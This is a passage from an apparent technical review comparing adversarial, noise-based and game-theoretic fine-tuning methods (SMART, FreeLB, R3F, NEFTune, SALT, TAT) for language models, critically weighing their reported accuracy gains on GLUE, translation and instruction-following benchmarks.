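Better ordinary fine-tuning can improve accuracy as much as adversarial methods do. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, 2020) trained RoBERTa-large for longer and corrected a known problem in the optimiser, without any perturbations. The model's median score rose from 84.4 to 89.1 on MRPC, from 66.2 to 68.4 on CoLA and from 86.6 to 87.4 on RTE. Earlier comparisons that used a weaker baseline may have credited adversarial methods with gains that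 better settings would also have produced.

Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on BERT-base, removing its adversarial penalty and its proximal term in turn. On RTE, ordinary fine-tuning scored 63.5% and full SMART scored 71.2%. SMART scored 70.8% without the penalty and 71.2% without the proximal term, so adding the penalty to the proximal term got about one more sentence pair right. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 84.8% without the penalty and 85.6% with both parts. Pretraining on related tasks helped more than SMART did on RTE, where MT-DNN scored 79.1% without adversarial training.

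The MNLI gain is better established. MNLI's development and test sets have nearly 10,000 pairs each, so a one-point difference is about 100 pairs. A separate group, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), also reproduced the gain in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, running the earlier methods on BERT-base five times each. On MNLI, ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.3%, FreeLB 85.5% and SMART 85.6%.

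They found almost no average gain on five other tasks, which covered dialogue, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning and finding names in text. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 56.3 on these, FreeLB 56.4, SMART 56.2 and standard adversarial training 55.5. On RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions from school exams, all three methods scored between 62.8% and 63.3%, below the 65.3% from ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, FreeLB scored 36.6% with one inner step size and 39.8% with another, compared with 39.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. A practitioner could therefore expect a modest gain on sentence classification but could not assume one on other tasks.

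### Smoother outputs and flatter minima

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to smoothness. A large model can fit a small training set with a function whose output changes sharply between a training example and a new example close to it. The penalty rules out many of these functions by making the output change slowly around each training example. A new sentence that resembles a training example then tends to get a similar answer.

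Zhu and colleagues measured this on RoBERTa-large. For each example that every model classified correctly, they searched for the small perturbation that raised the loss most, taking 2,000 steps instead of the few used in training. The table gives the median rise in loss, in ten-thousandths, followed by the model's score on the task. A smaller rise means a smoother model.

| Training | RTE | CoLA | MRPC |
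|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.1 / 86.7 | 6.1 / 69.9 | 102 / 91.7 |
| Standard adversarial | 4.7 / 87.4 | 128.2 / 70.8 | 57 / 91.2 |
| FreeLB | 3.0 / 89.2 | 1.4 / 71.4 | 36 / 91.2 |

FreeLB produced the smoothest model on all three tasks and the best score on two, which fits the explanation that smoothness improves accuracy. But on CoLA, the standard adversarial model scored higher than the ordinary model even though its loss rose 21 times as much. On MRPC, the ordinary model was the least smooth and scored highest. Smoothness around the inputs may contribute to accuracy, but in these results smoother models weren't consistently more accurate.

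Results on ambiguous examples provide some indirect support. Jiang and colleagues took MNLI examples that had each been labelled by five people and grouped them by how far the labellers agreed. SMART improved on ordinary RoBERTa in every group, and by more where the labellers disagreed. Its probabilities were also closer to the split in the human labels. A penalty on abrupt changes in output could have this effect by discouraging the model from fitting a doubtful label very confidently.

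Another explanation concerns the flatness of the loss minimum that training approaches. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. The loss on new data has its minimum at slightly different parameters from the training loss. This shift raises the loss only a little when the minimum is flat, so many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better.

There is a mathematical reason to connect flatness with adversarial training. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing that matrix by ΔW can have the same effect as perturbing the input:

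$$(W+\Delta W)\,x=W(x+\delta)\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad W\delta=\Delta W\,x$$

If such a δ exists and is small, a model that tolerates the perturbation also tolerates the change to its weights. But the identity covers only the first layer, and a flat minimum must also be flat with respect to the deeper layers. Zhu and colleagues changed the inputs, not the parameters, so their measurements don't test this explanation. A direct test would shift the parameters of ordinary and adversarially trained language models by the same amount and compare the rise in loss. A brief search found no such test, so the flat-minimum explanation is still a conjecture for these methods.

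Liu and colleagues offer a more tentative explanation for why language differs from images, where adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy. They suggest that perturbing embeddings may produce inputs closer to realistic data than perturbing pixels does, but they left the analysis to future work.

### Changes inside the encoder

Wu and colleagues looked at which part of the model the perturbations affect. In a fine-tuned BERT, the pretrained encoder turns each token's embedding into a contextual representation, a vector that takes account of the rest of the sentence. A small classifier, which starts untrained, then turns these vectors into an answer. A perturbation can increase the loss by changing the encoder's output substantially, or by changing it slightly in a way that the classifier is sensitive to. In the second case, training might improve the classifier but do little for the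 encoder.

To see which happened, they compared the encoder's output before and after each perturbation, using cosine similarity. On MNLI and film reviews, adversarial perturbations changed the output a lot, and accuracy rose by 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively. On HellaSwag, the perturbations changed the output no more than random noise did, even though they increased the loss more, and accuracy fell by 3.4 points. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four tasks that differ in many other ways.

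Their method, CreAT, tests the idea more directly because its inner search looks for a perturbation that both increases the loss and makes the encoder's new output less similar to its old one. On the five tasks where earlier methods had gained almost nothing on average, CreAT averaged 58.3, two points above ordinary fine-tuning, and it raised accuracy on RACE from 65.3% to 68.0%.

Wu and colleagues then separated the two goals of the search, running each version three times. DREAM tests understanding of dialogues, and AlphaNLI tests whether a model can identify the most plausible explanation of an event.

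| Perturbation in training | MNLI | DREAM | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Random | 84.1 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Increases the loss | 85.2 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Changes the encoder's output | 83.5 | 65.0 | 65.7 |
| Does both (CreAT) | 85.3 | 66.4 | 67.1 |

Perturbations aimed only at the encoder's output improved accuracy on the dialogue task DREAM and slightly on the commonsense task AlphaNLI, but on MNLI they did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly all of the gain on MNLI came from increasing the loss. The encoder explanation therefore fits DREAM and AlphaNLI better than MNLI, where the gain is best established.

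Pretraining provides another test of Wu and colleagues' account. Before fine-tuning, researchers normally discard the layer that predicts masked words, so little of the benefit should remain if an adversary affects mainly that layer. Wu and colleagues continued BERT-base's pretraining for the same number of steps with each method. After fine-tuning, HellaSwag accuracy was 42.6% with no adversary, 42.7% with FreeLB, 43.1% with standard adversarial training and 43.8% with CreAT. The order fits their account, though the differences are small.

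### Does random noise do as well?

In 2016, Miyato and colleagues found that random perturbations produced only a small part of the gain from adversarial ones on film reviews, so the computation spent searching for the worst perturbation was not wasted. But their model was not a BERT-style one, and the result might differ for a model that already has good representations from pretraining.

Aghajanyan and colleagues replaced SMART's search with random noise. Their method, R3F, adds a random vector z to the embeddings and penalises the resulting change in output:

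$$\ell\big(f(x,\theta),y\big)+\lambda\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x,\theta)\,\|\,f(x+z,\theta)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+z,\theta)\,\|\,f(x,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Each entry of z comes from a normal or uniform distribution with a scale of 0.00001. There are no inner steps and no proximal term. A variant called R4F also limits how strongly the final classifier can amplify changes in its input. If a backward pass costs twice as much as a forward pass, an ordinary update costs three units, R3F costs four and SMART costs at least six.

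Aghajanyan and colleagues gave each method they ran the same tuning budget and repeated the best settings with ten seeds, a stronger design than most earlier papers used. On RoBERTa-large, R3F's median score was 91.2 on MRPC and 70.6 on CoLA, compared with 89.1 and 68.4 for the improved version of ordinary fine-tuning. On MNLI, R3F's best run reached 91.1%, the same as SMART's published result. They conclude that noise matches or outperforms the adversarial methods with a fraction of the compute.

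Two results in the same paper are less favourable to R3F. On film reviews, its median accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 96.9% for improved ordinary fine-tuning. On RTE, where SMART had its largest reported gain for RoBERTa, R3F's best run scored 88.5%, compared with SMART's published score of 92.0%. That gap is about ten sentence pairs in RTE's development set.

Aghajanyan and colleagues, who introduced R3F, attribute its gains to reducing "representational collapse", in which fine-tuning on one task destroys information in the pretrained model that would be useful for others. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Models fine-tuned with R3F or R4F gave the best results on all six, ahead of SMART, and ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst. The experiment shows that these methods preserve more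 general information, but not that this raises accuracy on the original task, since both effects could result from milder fine-tuning.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, random perturbations gave 84.1% accuracy on MNLI, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning, while adversarial ones raised it to 85.2%. This is evidence against the claim that any small perturbation is enough, but it doesn't refute R3F. Wu and colleagues trained the model to give the correct label on the noisy input, whereas R3F penalises the difference between the model's outputs on the clean and noisy inputs. The choice of objective may matter more than the source of the perturbation.

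Dropout may matter too. SMART and R3F both compare the outputs of two passes through the network, and if each pass switches off different units, the outputs will differ even when the inputs are identical. With perturbations as small as 0.00001, the penalty might mostly reduce the model's sensitivity to dropout, so it would make little difference whether an adversary chose the perturbation. An experiment to separate these effects would need to keep the penalty and the dropout the same and change only how the perturbation is chosen.

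*Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) cites R3F's results as showing that it outperforms FreeLB and SMART, so it includes R3F but not the other two among its baselines. Because it doesn't repeat the comparison, it adds no new evidence that random noise works better than adversarial perturbations.

### From classifiers to chatbots

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings of generative models as they learn to follow instructions. It draws a number between −1 and 1 for every entry of every embedding and multiplies it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the length of each embedding, and α sets the amount of noise. It then trains on the noisy embeddings in the ordinary way. With α = 5 and 100 tokens, each entry of a 4,096-number embedding changes by at most about 0.008. NEFTune borrows the scaling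 rule from FreeLB but drops the adversarial search.

NEFTune adds noise to a model's embeddings during fine-tuning. It was tested on AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. When Meta's LLaMA-2-7B was fine-tuned on the Alpaca training set, the noise raised its win rate from 29.8% to 64.7%. For three other training sets, the gains were between 7.5 and 9.3 points. FreeLB helped much less in a direct comparison on LLaMA-1-7B, with ChatGPT as the judge. The win rate was 62.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB after its hyperparameters were tuned, and 67.5% with NEFTune.

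These are preferences between answers, not measurements of accuracy. NEFTune left scores about the same on four multiple-choice benchmarks, which do have correct answers. It also made answers much longer, from an average of 375 characters to 1,062 for the Alpaca model, and both people and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested whether length explained the gain, using LLaMA-1 fine-tuned on the Alpaca data. Ordinary fine-tuning won 32.4% of comparisons and NEFTune won 62.0%. Asking the ordinary model for a long and comprehensive response raised its win rate to 48.0%, closing about half the gap. Forcing it to keep writing until its answers were as long as NEFTune's raised the rate only to 38.6%. Length therefore explains part of the gain, but probably not all of it.

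The size of the gain is also uncertain. The team trained with three noise levels and reported the one that did best on AlpacaEval, and it used the same seed for every run. In a small human study, team members compared the two models' answers to 140 instructions, with each pair shown in random order. They preferred NEFTune's answer 88 times and the ordinary model's 30 times, with 22 draws. Excluding draws, they preferred NEFTune 75% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it in 93% of comparisons of the same kind.

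Jain and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from copying the style and wording of a small training set. In support of this, the NEFTune model had a higher loss on its own training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction set. Its answers to training questions also shared fewer words with the reference answers. The general explanation is the same as for small classification datasets, that perturbation limits overfitting, and it doesn't require the perturbation to be adversarial.

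More recent work on accuracy has mostly continued to use random noise. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) injects it into selected layers of small models. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 25.4 to 27.8 on a mathematics benchmark with one noise level, and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 26.9 to 28.4 with another. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) applies NEFTune to labelling companies, dates and other items in 1,693 financial sentences, and cites the AlpacaEval gains in support. Those gains are higher win rates for chatbot answers, which are weak evidence that noise will improve labelling.

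Nobody appears to have shown that the BERT-era accuracy gain holds in current large models. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled comparison of adversarial perturbations, random noise and well-tuned ordinary fine-tuning for accuracy on such models. The 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues still cites FreeLB as improving generalisation in large language models, but the FreeLB paper tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Recent work that adversarially perturbs the embeddings of large models has a different aim. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) describes this training as a defence against prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The training objective includes a separate loss on ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness.

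## Should the model anticipate the adversary's move?

In the standard loop, the model's update treats the perturbation as a constant. Zuo and colleagues think this lowers accuracy. Their method, SALT (Stackelberg Adversarial Regularization), accounts for how the perturbation would shift if the parameters changed. SALT scored higher than SMART and FreeLB in most of their experiments. The reason for the gain is less certain, because accounting for this shift makes no difference to the update when the search finds the single worst perturbation.

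### A leader and a follower

One objection to the min-max game is that it gives the model and the adversary equal priority, although only the model contributes to accuracy on ordinary data. The adversary's search may then produce perturbations so strong that the model underfits, fitting even its unperturbed training data poorly. Zuo and colleagues report that keeping K and ε small doesn't reliably prevent this.

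Their remedy comes from an economic model by Heinrich von Stackelberg in which one firm moves before another. Suppose that a product's price is 12 minus the total number of units for sale, and that production costs nothing. If two firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm, the leader, commits first, it can work out how its rival will respond to each output it might choose. Its best choice is then 6 units, the rival's best response is 3, and the leader earns 18.

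In SALT, the model is the leader and the perturbation search is the follower. The search is a fixed procedure, K steps of gradient ascent from a random start, so its result is a function of the parameters, δᴷ(θ). The training objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal F(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i,\theta),y_i\big)+\alpha\,\ell_v\big(x_i,\delta_i^{K}(\theta),\theta\big)\Big]$$

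where ℓᵥ is the Kullback–Leibler penalty from virtual adversarial training.

### The Stackelberg gradient

The parameters affect the penalty in two ways, through the network that processes the perturbed input and through the search that produced the perturbation. For one example, the chain rule gives a term for each:

$$\frac{d\mathcal F}{d\theta}=\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}+\alpha\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial\theta}+\alpha\,\frac{\partial \ell_v}{\partial\delta^{K}}\,\frac{d\delta^{K}}{d\theta}$$

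The first two terms are the usual update. The last term, which is new, multiplies the rate at which the penalty changes with the perturbation by the rate at which the perturbation changes with the parameters. Zuo and colleagues call the whole expression the Stackelberg gradient.

To compute dδᴷ/dθ they use unrolling, which means writing out the K ascent steps in order and differentiating through each one. The random start doesn't depend on θ, so the derivative begins at zero. If no step needs projecting back into the ε-ball, each step updates it by

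$$\frac{d\delta^{k}}{d\theta}=\Big(I+\eta\frac{\partial^2\ell_v}{\partial\delta^2}\Big)\frac{d\delta^{k-1}}{d\theta}+\eta\,\frac{\partial^2\ell_v}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}$$

where I is the identity matrix and the second derivatives are those at δᵏ⁻¹. With K = 1, only the last part remains.

The logistic classifier from the earlier example, with w = (2, −1) and x = (0.6, 0.2), shows the effect. For simplicity, the search takes one plain gradient step of η = 0.2 from zero to increase the true-label loss, which gives δ = (−0.108, 0.054). The usual gradient for the weights is (−0.160, −0.082). Differentiating through the search adds (−0.003, −0.030), which makes the second entry more than a third larger in magnitude. Raising the second weight from −1 towards zero makes the loss less steep at the input, so the next search step would be shorter, a benefit that the usual update does not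 account for.

For a real model, dδ/dθ is too large to store. BERT-base has about 110 million parameters and 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token sentence would need a matrix of 1.7 trillion entries. But the update needs only the product of this matrix with one vector, v = ∂ℓᵥ/∂δ. A Hessian-vector product, which multiplies a matrix of second derivatives by a vector without building the matrix, is enough. One way to approximate it is to compute the ordinary parameter gradient at two nearby perturbations and subtract:

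$$v\,\frac{\partial^2\ell_v}{\partial\delta\,\partial\theta}\approx\frac{1}{2r}\left[\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial\theta}(\delta+rv)-\frac{\partial\ell_v}{\partial\theta}(\delta-rv)\right]$$

where r is a small number. This takes two backward passes per unrolled step. Zuo and colleagues say the overhead is not significant, but they give no timings. By the K + 2 count for virtual adversarial training, an update would go from three backward passes to five with K = 1, and from four to eight with K = 2.

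### Results on translation and GLUE

The table gives BLEU scores for translation, and the other two rows give development-set scores for BERT-base. The GLUE average covers eight of the nine tasks.

| Test | Ordinary training | FreeLB | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese (133,000 pairs) | 30.3 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German–English (161,000 pairs) | 34.7 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
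| French–English (224,000 pairs) | 38.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English–German, WMT'16 (4.5 million pairs) | 28.4 | 29.0 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE average | 81.5 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| ANLI | 46.8 | – | 47.8 | 49.3 |

The translation results are the stronger evidence. Zuo and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves and averaged three runs on the small datasets. On those datasets, SALT beat ordinary training by 1.5 to 2.5 BLEU and SMART by 0.8 to 1.3. On the large dataset, WMT'16, it beat ordinary training by 1.2 and SMART by 0.5.

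On GLUE, SALT's average was also higher than BERT-large's 84.0, though BERT-large has about three times as many parameters. But the SMART scores come from SMART's own paper, and the SALT scores are the best result on each dataset. SALT's 1.7-point lead on RTE is about five sentence pairs. On MNLI, it scored 0.5 points higher than SMART on the matched genres and 0.2 lower on the mismatched ones. On the GLUE test sets, SALT averaged 82.0, FreeLB 81.2 and plain BERT 80.0, but SALT led FreeLB by only 0.1 points on matched MNLI. There are no test scores for SMART with BERT-base.

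ANLI is a natural language inference dataset whose writers looked for examples that a model got wrong. Zuo and colleagues present it as a test of adversarial robustness, but the writers were not attacking SALT-trained models. The result on ANLI is therefore closer to a measure of accuracy on difficult examples than to a measure of resistance to a new attack.

SALT was also less sensitive to its settings. Its German–English scores stayed fairly level over a wide range of ε, unlike SMART's, and the number of search steps made little difference. On film reviews, SALT was better calibrated than BERT or SMART, meaning its confidence was closer to its accuracy. BERT and SMART were more often overconfident.

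The most direct evidence for the underfitting claim is that SALT reached lower training and validation losses than SMART on two GLUE tasks. But SMART's proximal term, which limits each update, may also have slowed its fitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of perturbation strength.

### When the extra term vanishes

The model already leads in the min-max formula, because the parameters are set first and the worst perturbation is chosen in response. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that the game with the classifier as leader has an equilibrium, and that the network at this equilibrium is the target of ordinary adversarial training. The idea of a learner that leads also predates SALT. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024)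 cites a 2011 version by Brückner and Scheffer.

Moving first isn't an advantage in a zero-sum game, either. The two firms in the economic example can both lose from overproduction, but in a zero-sum game the first mover only gives the opponent more information. When Gao and colleagues compared orders of play on a finite dataset, the classifier's equilibrium loss was highest when it moved first.

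SALT could still improve the update, but only if the search is inexact. If the search finds a unique worst perturbation, the usual update is already exact by Danskin's theorem, and SALT's extra term is zero. If that perturbation is inside the ε-ball, the loss is at a peak, so the gradient ∂ℓ/∂δ is zero. If it is on the edge, the gradient points straight out of the ball. A small change in θ can then only move the perturbation along the edge, at right angles to the gradient, which doesn't change the loss to first order.

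For the linear classifier, the worst perturbation with an ℓ2 bound is δ = −εw/‖w‖ when the label is +1. Its length is always ε, so δ·δ = ε² for every w. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\delta\cdot\frac{d\delta}{dw}=0$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to δ is −(1 − p)w, where p is the probability of the right label. This gradient is parallel to δ, so its product with dδ/dw is also zero. In the earlier training round, w went from (2, −1) to about (2.07, −0.93), and the worst δ moved from (−0.268, 0.134) to (−0.274, 0.123), almost exactly at right angles to w.

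The extra term is also zero under an ℓ∞ bound when the solution changes smoothly. Each entry of the worst perturbation is either at the bound, where it stays, or inside it, where the slope of the loss is zero. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that the term is generally nonzero when the bound applies, even if the attack and the training use the same loss. But the paper's own conditions for an exact optimum imply that the term is zero.

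Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that gradient ascent finds only local peaks, but argued that the theorem still applies because a local peak is the true maximum within some smaller region. This holds only if the search reaches a peak. Zuo and colleagues used one step for translation and two for GLUE, so their search will often stop before reaching one. SALT's extra term therefore corrects for an unfinished search and doesn't change which player leads the game.

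### Does the correction explain the gain?

The extra term can't make up for every failed search. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which the adversary chooses a number x′ between −1 and 1 to maximise max(x′, 0)². The maximum is at x′ = 1, but the function is zero for all negative x′. If the search stops at a negative number, the parameter gradient is zero and training can't proceed. The slope with respect to x′ is also zero there, so SALT's correction would add nothing.

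The correction also depends on the type of search step. A tiny change in the parameters almost never changes the sign of a gradient entry, so the derivative of a sign step is zero almost everywhere. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) reports that differentiating through the fast gradient sign method while training image networks took longer and made no significant difference, as expected with a zero derivative.

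Zhang and colleagues used steps without the sign operation, so the term did not disappear. They also replaced unrolling with a direct formula, because the chain rule is not rigorous at points where projection is not smooth. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller of their two bounds, their method, FAST-BAT, classified 48.8% of images correctly under a 50-step attack, compared with 45.5% for training with one sign step and 44.6% for two. Training with a seven-step search reached 50.6% but took about six times as long as FAST-BAT.

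FAST-BAT improved robustness, but its clean accuracy was lower than that of one-step training (80.0% against 82.4%), and clean accuracy is what SALT is meant to improve. It is also unclear whether the extra term caused the robustness gain, because FAST-BAT changed the search steps too. Zhang and colleagues varied the term's weight but did not report a run with the weight at zero and everything else unchanged.

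The SALT experiments also lack this comparison, and the published settings make it more important. For English–Vietnamese translation, the starting noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 and the search takes one step with η = 0.00001. With a plain gradient step, the extra term is proportional to η, which is 20,000 times smaller here than in the logistic example, so the term would be tiny unless the penalty curved very sharply. Zuo and colleagues also tried Adam, an optimiser whose first step is close to a sign step, and found only marginal differences. With either method, the final perturbation would probably be mostly the random starting noise.

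If the code follows these settings, the bound may not matter either. With 512 numbers per token, the starting noise for a 20-token sentence has a length of about 0.01, a tenth of the 0.1 allowed. If perturbations never reach the bound, that could explain why SALT is stable as ε grows, but not why SMART's scores fall. Zuo and colleagues don't report the size of the extra term, so the translation gains are better established than the leader–follower explanation for them.

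A brief search found no independent replication of the language results. *ARCH* (2021), on reducing the computation needed for adversarial regularisation, cites SALT, and Zhang and colleagues discuss SALT but don't use it as a baseline. Zuo and colleagues note that unrolling did not reliably improve generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. They expect unrolling to work better in SALT because it is applied to changes in embeddings, which involve far fewer numbers than the parameters of a second network.

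### Different objectives for the two players

Robey and colleagues criticise the zero-sum game for a different reason, which applies even when the search is exact. Training against attacks aims to reduce the number of errors, but an error count changes in whole-number steps and gives gradient methods no slope to follow, so both players use a smooth loss instead. This is reasonable for the model because the loss, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the error count, so reducing the loss also limits the errors. The adversary has no such guarantee, because a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean an error.

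Suppose a classifier has three labels. One perturbation gives the right label a probability of 0.40 and the two wrong ones 0.30 each, so the classifier still answers correctly, with a loss of 0.92. Another gives the right label 0.45 and the wrong ones 0.50 and 0.05, so the classifier answers wrongly, but the loss is 0.80. An adversary that maximises the loss picks the first perturbation, even though only the second causes an error. This can't happen with only two labels, because a higher loss always means a higher probability for the wrong label.

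Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. For each wrong label, the adversary finds the perturbation that most raises that label's score relative to the correct label's, then uses the most damaging of these perturbations. The model still minimises the smooth loss, so the game is no longer zero-sum. SALT keeps the same penalty for both players, but the perturbation that most changes a model's output need not cause an error either.

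On CIFAR-10, models trained with the resulting algorithm, BETA, were about as robust as those trained with standard adversarial training and did not show robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and describes BETA as free of heuristics. The argument for separate objectives is sound for classifiers with three or more labels, but BETA's image results don't show whether it would make a language model more accurate on ordinary text.

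## What changes when the adversary aims at the model's current mistakes?

Robey and colleagues' adversary runs a separate search towards every wrong label, so the computation it needs grows with the number of labels. *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding* (Pereira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method, TAT, that searches towards only one wrong label per example and favours labels that the model has been predicting by mistake. TAT scored half a point higher than untargeted virtual adversarial training on GLUE, and about three points higher on two datasets that differ sharply from the training data. But most of the GLUE gain comes from tasks with only one wrong label, where the adversary has no choice of target.

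The idea came from the pattern of BERT's errors on MNLI. When ordinary fine-tuned BERT mislabels an entailment or a contradiction, it usually predicts "neutral" rather than the opposite label. An untargeted search doesn't use this information.

### The algorithm line by line

TAT changes two lines of virtual adversarial training, the choice of a target label and the use of that target in the search. For an example x with true label y, it works as follows:

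1. Draw a small random perturbation δ from a normal distribution.
2. Pick a target yₜ from the wrong labels, with probability proportional to e(y, yₜ), a running tally of how often the model predicts yₜ when the right answer is y.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss the model would have if yₜ were the right answer.
4. Move δ against that gradient, which makes the target more likely, and cut off any entry larger than ε.
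5. Do steps 3 and 4 K times in all.
6. Update the parameters to reduce the ordinary loss and the difference between the outputs with and without δ.

In symbols, the search step and the update are

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(\delta-\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta,\theta),\,y_t\big)\Big)$$

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\nabla_{\theta}\Big[\ell\big(f(x,\theta),\,y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(f(x,\theta),\,f(x+\delta,\theta)\big)\Big]$$

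The target label appears only in the search. Pereira and colleagues use K = 1, which makes training take roughly twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning and about as long as virtual adversarial training.

The tally starts equal for all wrong labels, and the software updates it on every pass over the data. Suppose the model has mislabelled 16 entailment pairs, 12 as "neutral" and 4 as "contradiction". Each entailment pair, including those the model already labels correctly, then has a 75% chance of a push towards "neutral" and a 25% chance of a push towards "contradiction". The chances would be the same with 1,200 and 400 errors. TAT therefore only changes the direction in which each example moves, and doesn't put more effort into labels that cause more mistakes.

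An untargeted search that raises the loss on the true label already pushes hardest towards the model's most likely mistake. If the model gives an entailment pair probabilities of 0.7 for entailment, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction, the search pushes the three labels' scores in the proportions −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, which favours "neutral". When TAT targets "neutral", the proportions are −0.7, +0.8 and −0.1, so the push raises only that label's score. However, TAT picks its target from the average over all entailment pairs rather than from the model's probabilities for this pair. Virtual adversarial training doesn't use the label, and its search may even make the right answer more likely.

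Regression tasks have no wrong labels to count, so Pereira and colleagues divide the range of scores into ten bins and keep the tally by bin. STS-B, the only regression task in GLUE, rates the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5, so each bin is half a point wide. If the true score is 4.2 and the model often predicts between 3.0 and 3.5 in such cases, the software will often pick that bin. It then draws a random value from the bin, such as 3.3, and pushes the prediction towards it.

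As a control, the team replaced the running tally with the error counts of an ordinarily fine-tuned model. This performed similarly, so the mistakes need not be current ones. Perhaps BERT's confusions change little during training, or the choice of target hardly matters. A run that gave every wrong label an equal chance would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. Even that run might show little on MNLI, because moving from a 75/25 split to equal chances changes the target for only a quarter of the entailment pairs.

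### Where the GLUE gain comes from

On the GLUE development sets, BERT-base averaged 81.5 with ordinary fine-tuning, 83.5 with FreeLB, 83.7 with virtual adversarial training and 84.2 with TAT. TAT thus gained 2.7 points over ordinary fine-tuning, but virtual adversarial training, which is untargeted, gained 2.2.

| Task (score) | Possible labels | Virtual adversarial training | TAT |
|---|---|---|---|
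| RTE (accuracy) | 2 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 2 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| QQP (accuracy) | 2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 2 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 2 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SST, short film reviews (accuracy) | 2 | 93.3 | 93.6 |
| MNLI, matched (accuracy) | 3 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched (accuracy) | 3 | 85.7 | 85.9 |
| STS-B (correlation) | ten bins | 90.0 | 90.8 |

Six of the eight tasks have only two labels, so the tally always gives the one wrong label a probability of 100%, regardless of the model's past mistakes. These six tasks still account for more than three-quarters of TAT's half-point lead in the average. RTE alone accounts for a third, and its 1.4-point gain is about four sentence pairs.

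Something other than the tally must explain TAT's lead on these tasks. It may be that TAT always pushes towards the wrong answer, while virtual adversarial training can push either way, depending on its random start. The lead could also be due to chance. TAT's target depends on the true label, so label leakage, which Zuo and colleagues blamed for the weaker results of true-label training, should make TAT do worse. But TAT's perturbations are so small that they may leak little about the label.

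MNLI is the only GLUE task with three labels, so it is the best one for detecting an effect of the tally. TAT beats virtual adversarial training there by about 70 pairs on the matched genres and 20 on the mismatched ones. Pereira and colleagues don't say how many runs they made, and accuracy can vary by a similar amount between runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on the matched genres ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. TAT's 1.7-point gain over ordinary training is larger than that range, but its 0.7-point lead over virtual adversarial training is well within it.

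TAT averaged 82.8 on the GLUE test sets, compared with 80.0 for BERT-base and 82.4 for BERT-large. The team did not submit the untargeted methods because GLUE limits submissions. TAT's average is 0.8 points higher than the one Zuo and colleagues report for SALT, but SALT did slightly better on the development sets, and the two methods' results come from different papers.

Two further analyses compare TAT only with ordinary training. TAT helped most on MNLI pairs where human labellers disagreed, but Jiang and colleagues had found the same for SMART. Pereira and colleagues also plotted the training loss on MNLI and found a wider and flatter surface with TAT. This plot supports the flat-minimum explanation more directly than measurements that perturb only the inputs, but without a matching plot for virtual adversarial training, it can't show whether the choice of target contributes to the flatness.

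### Other datasets and other languages

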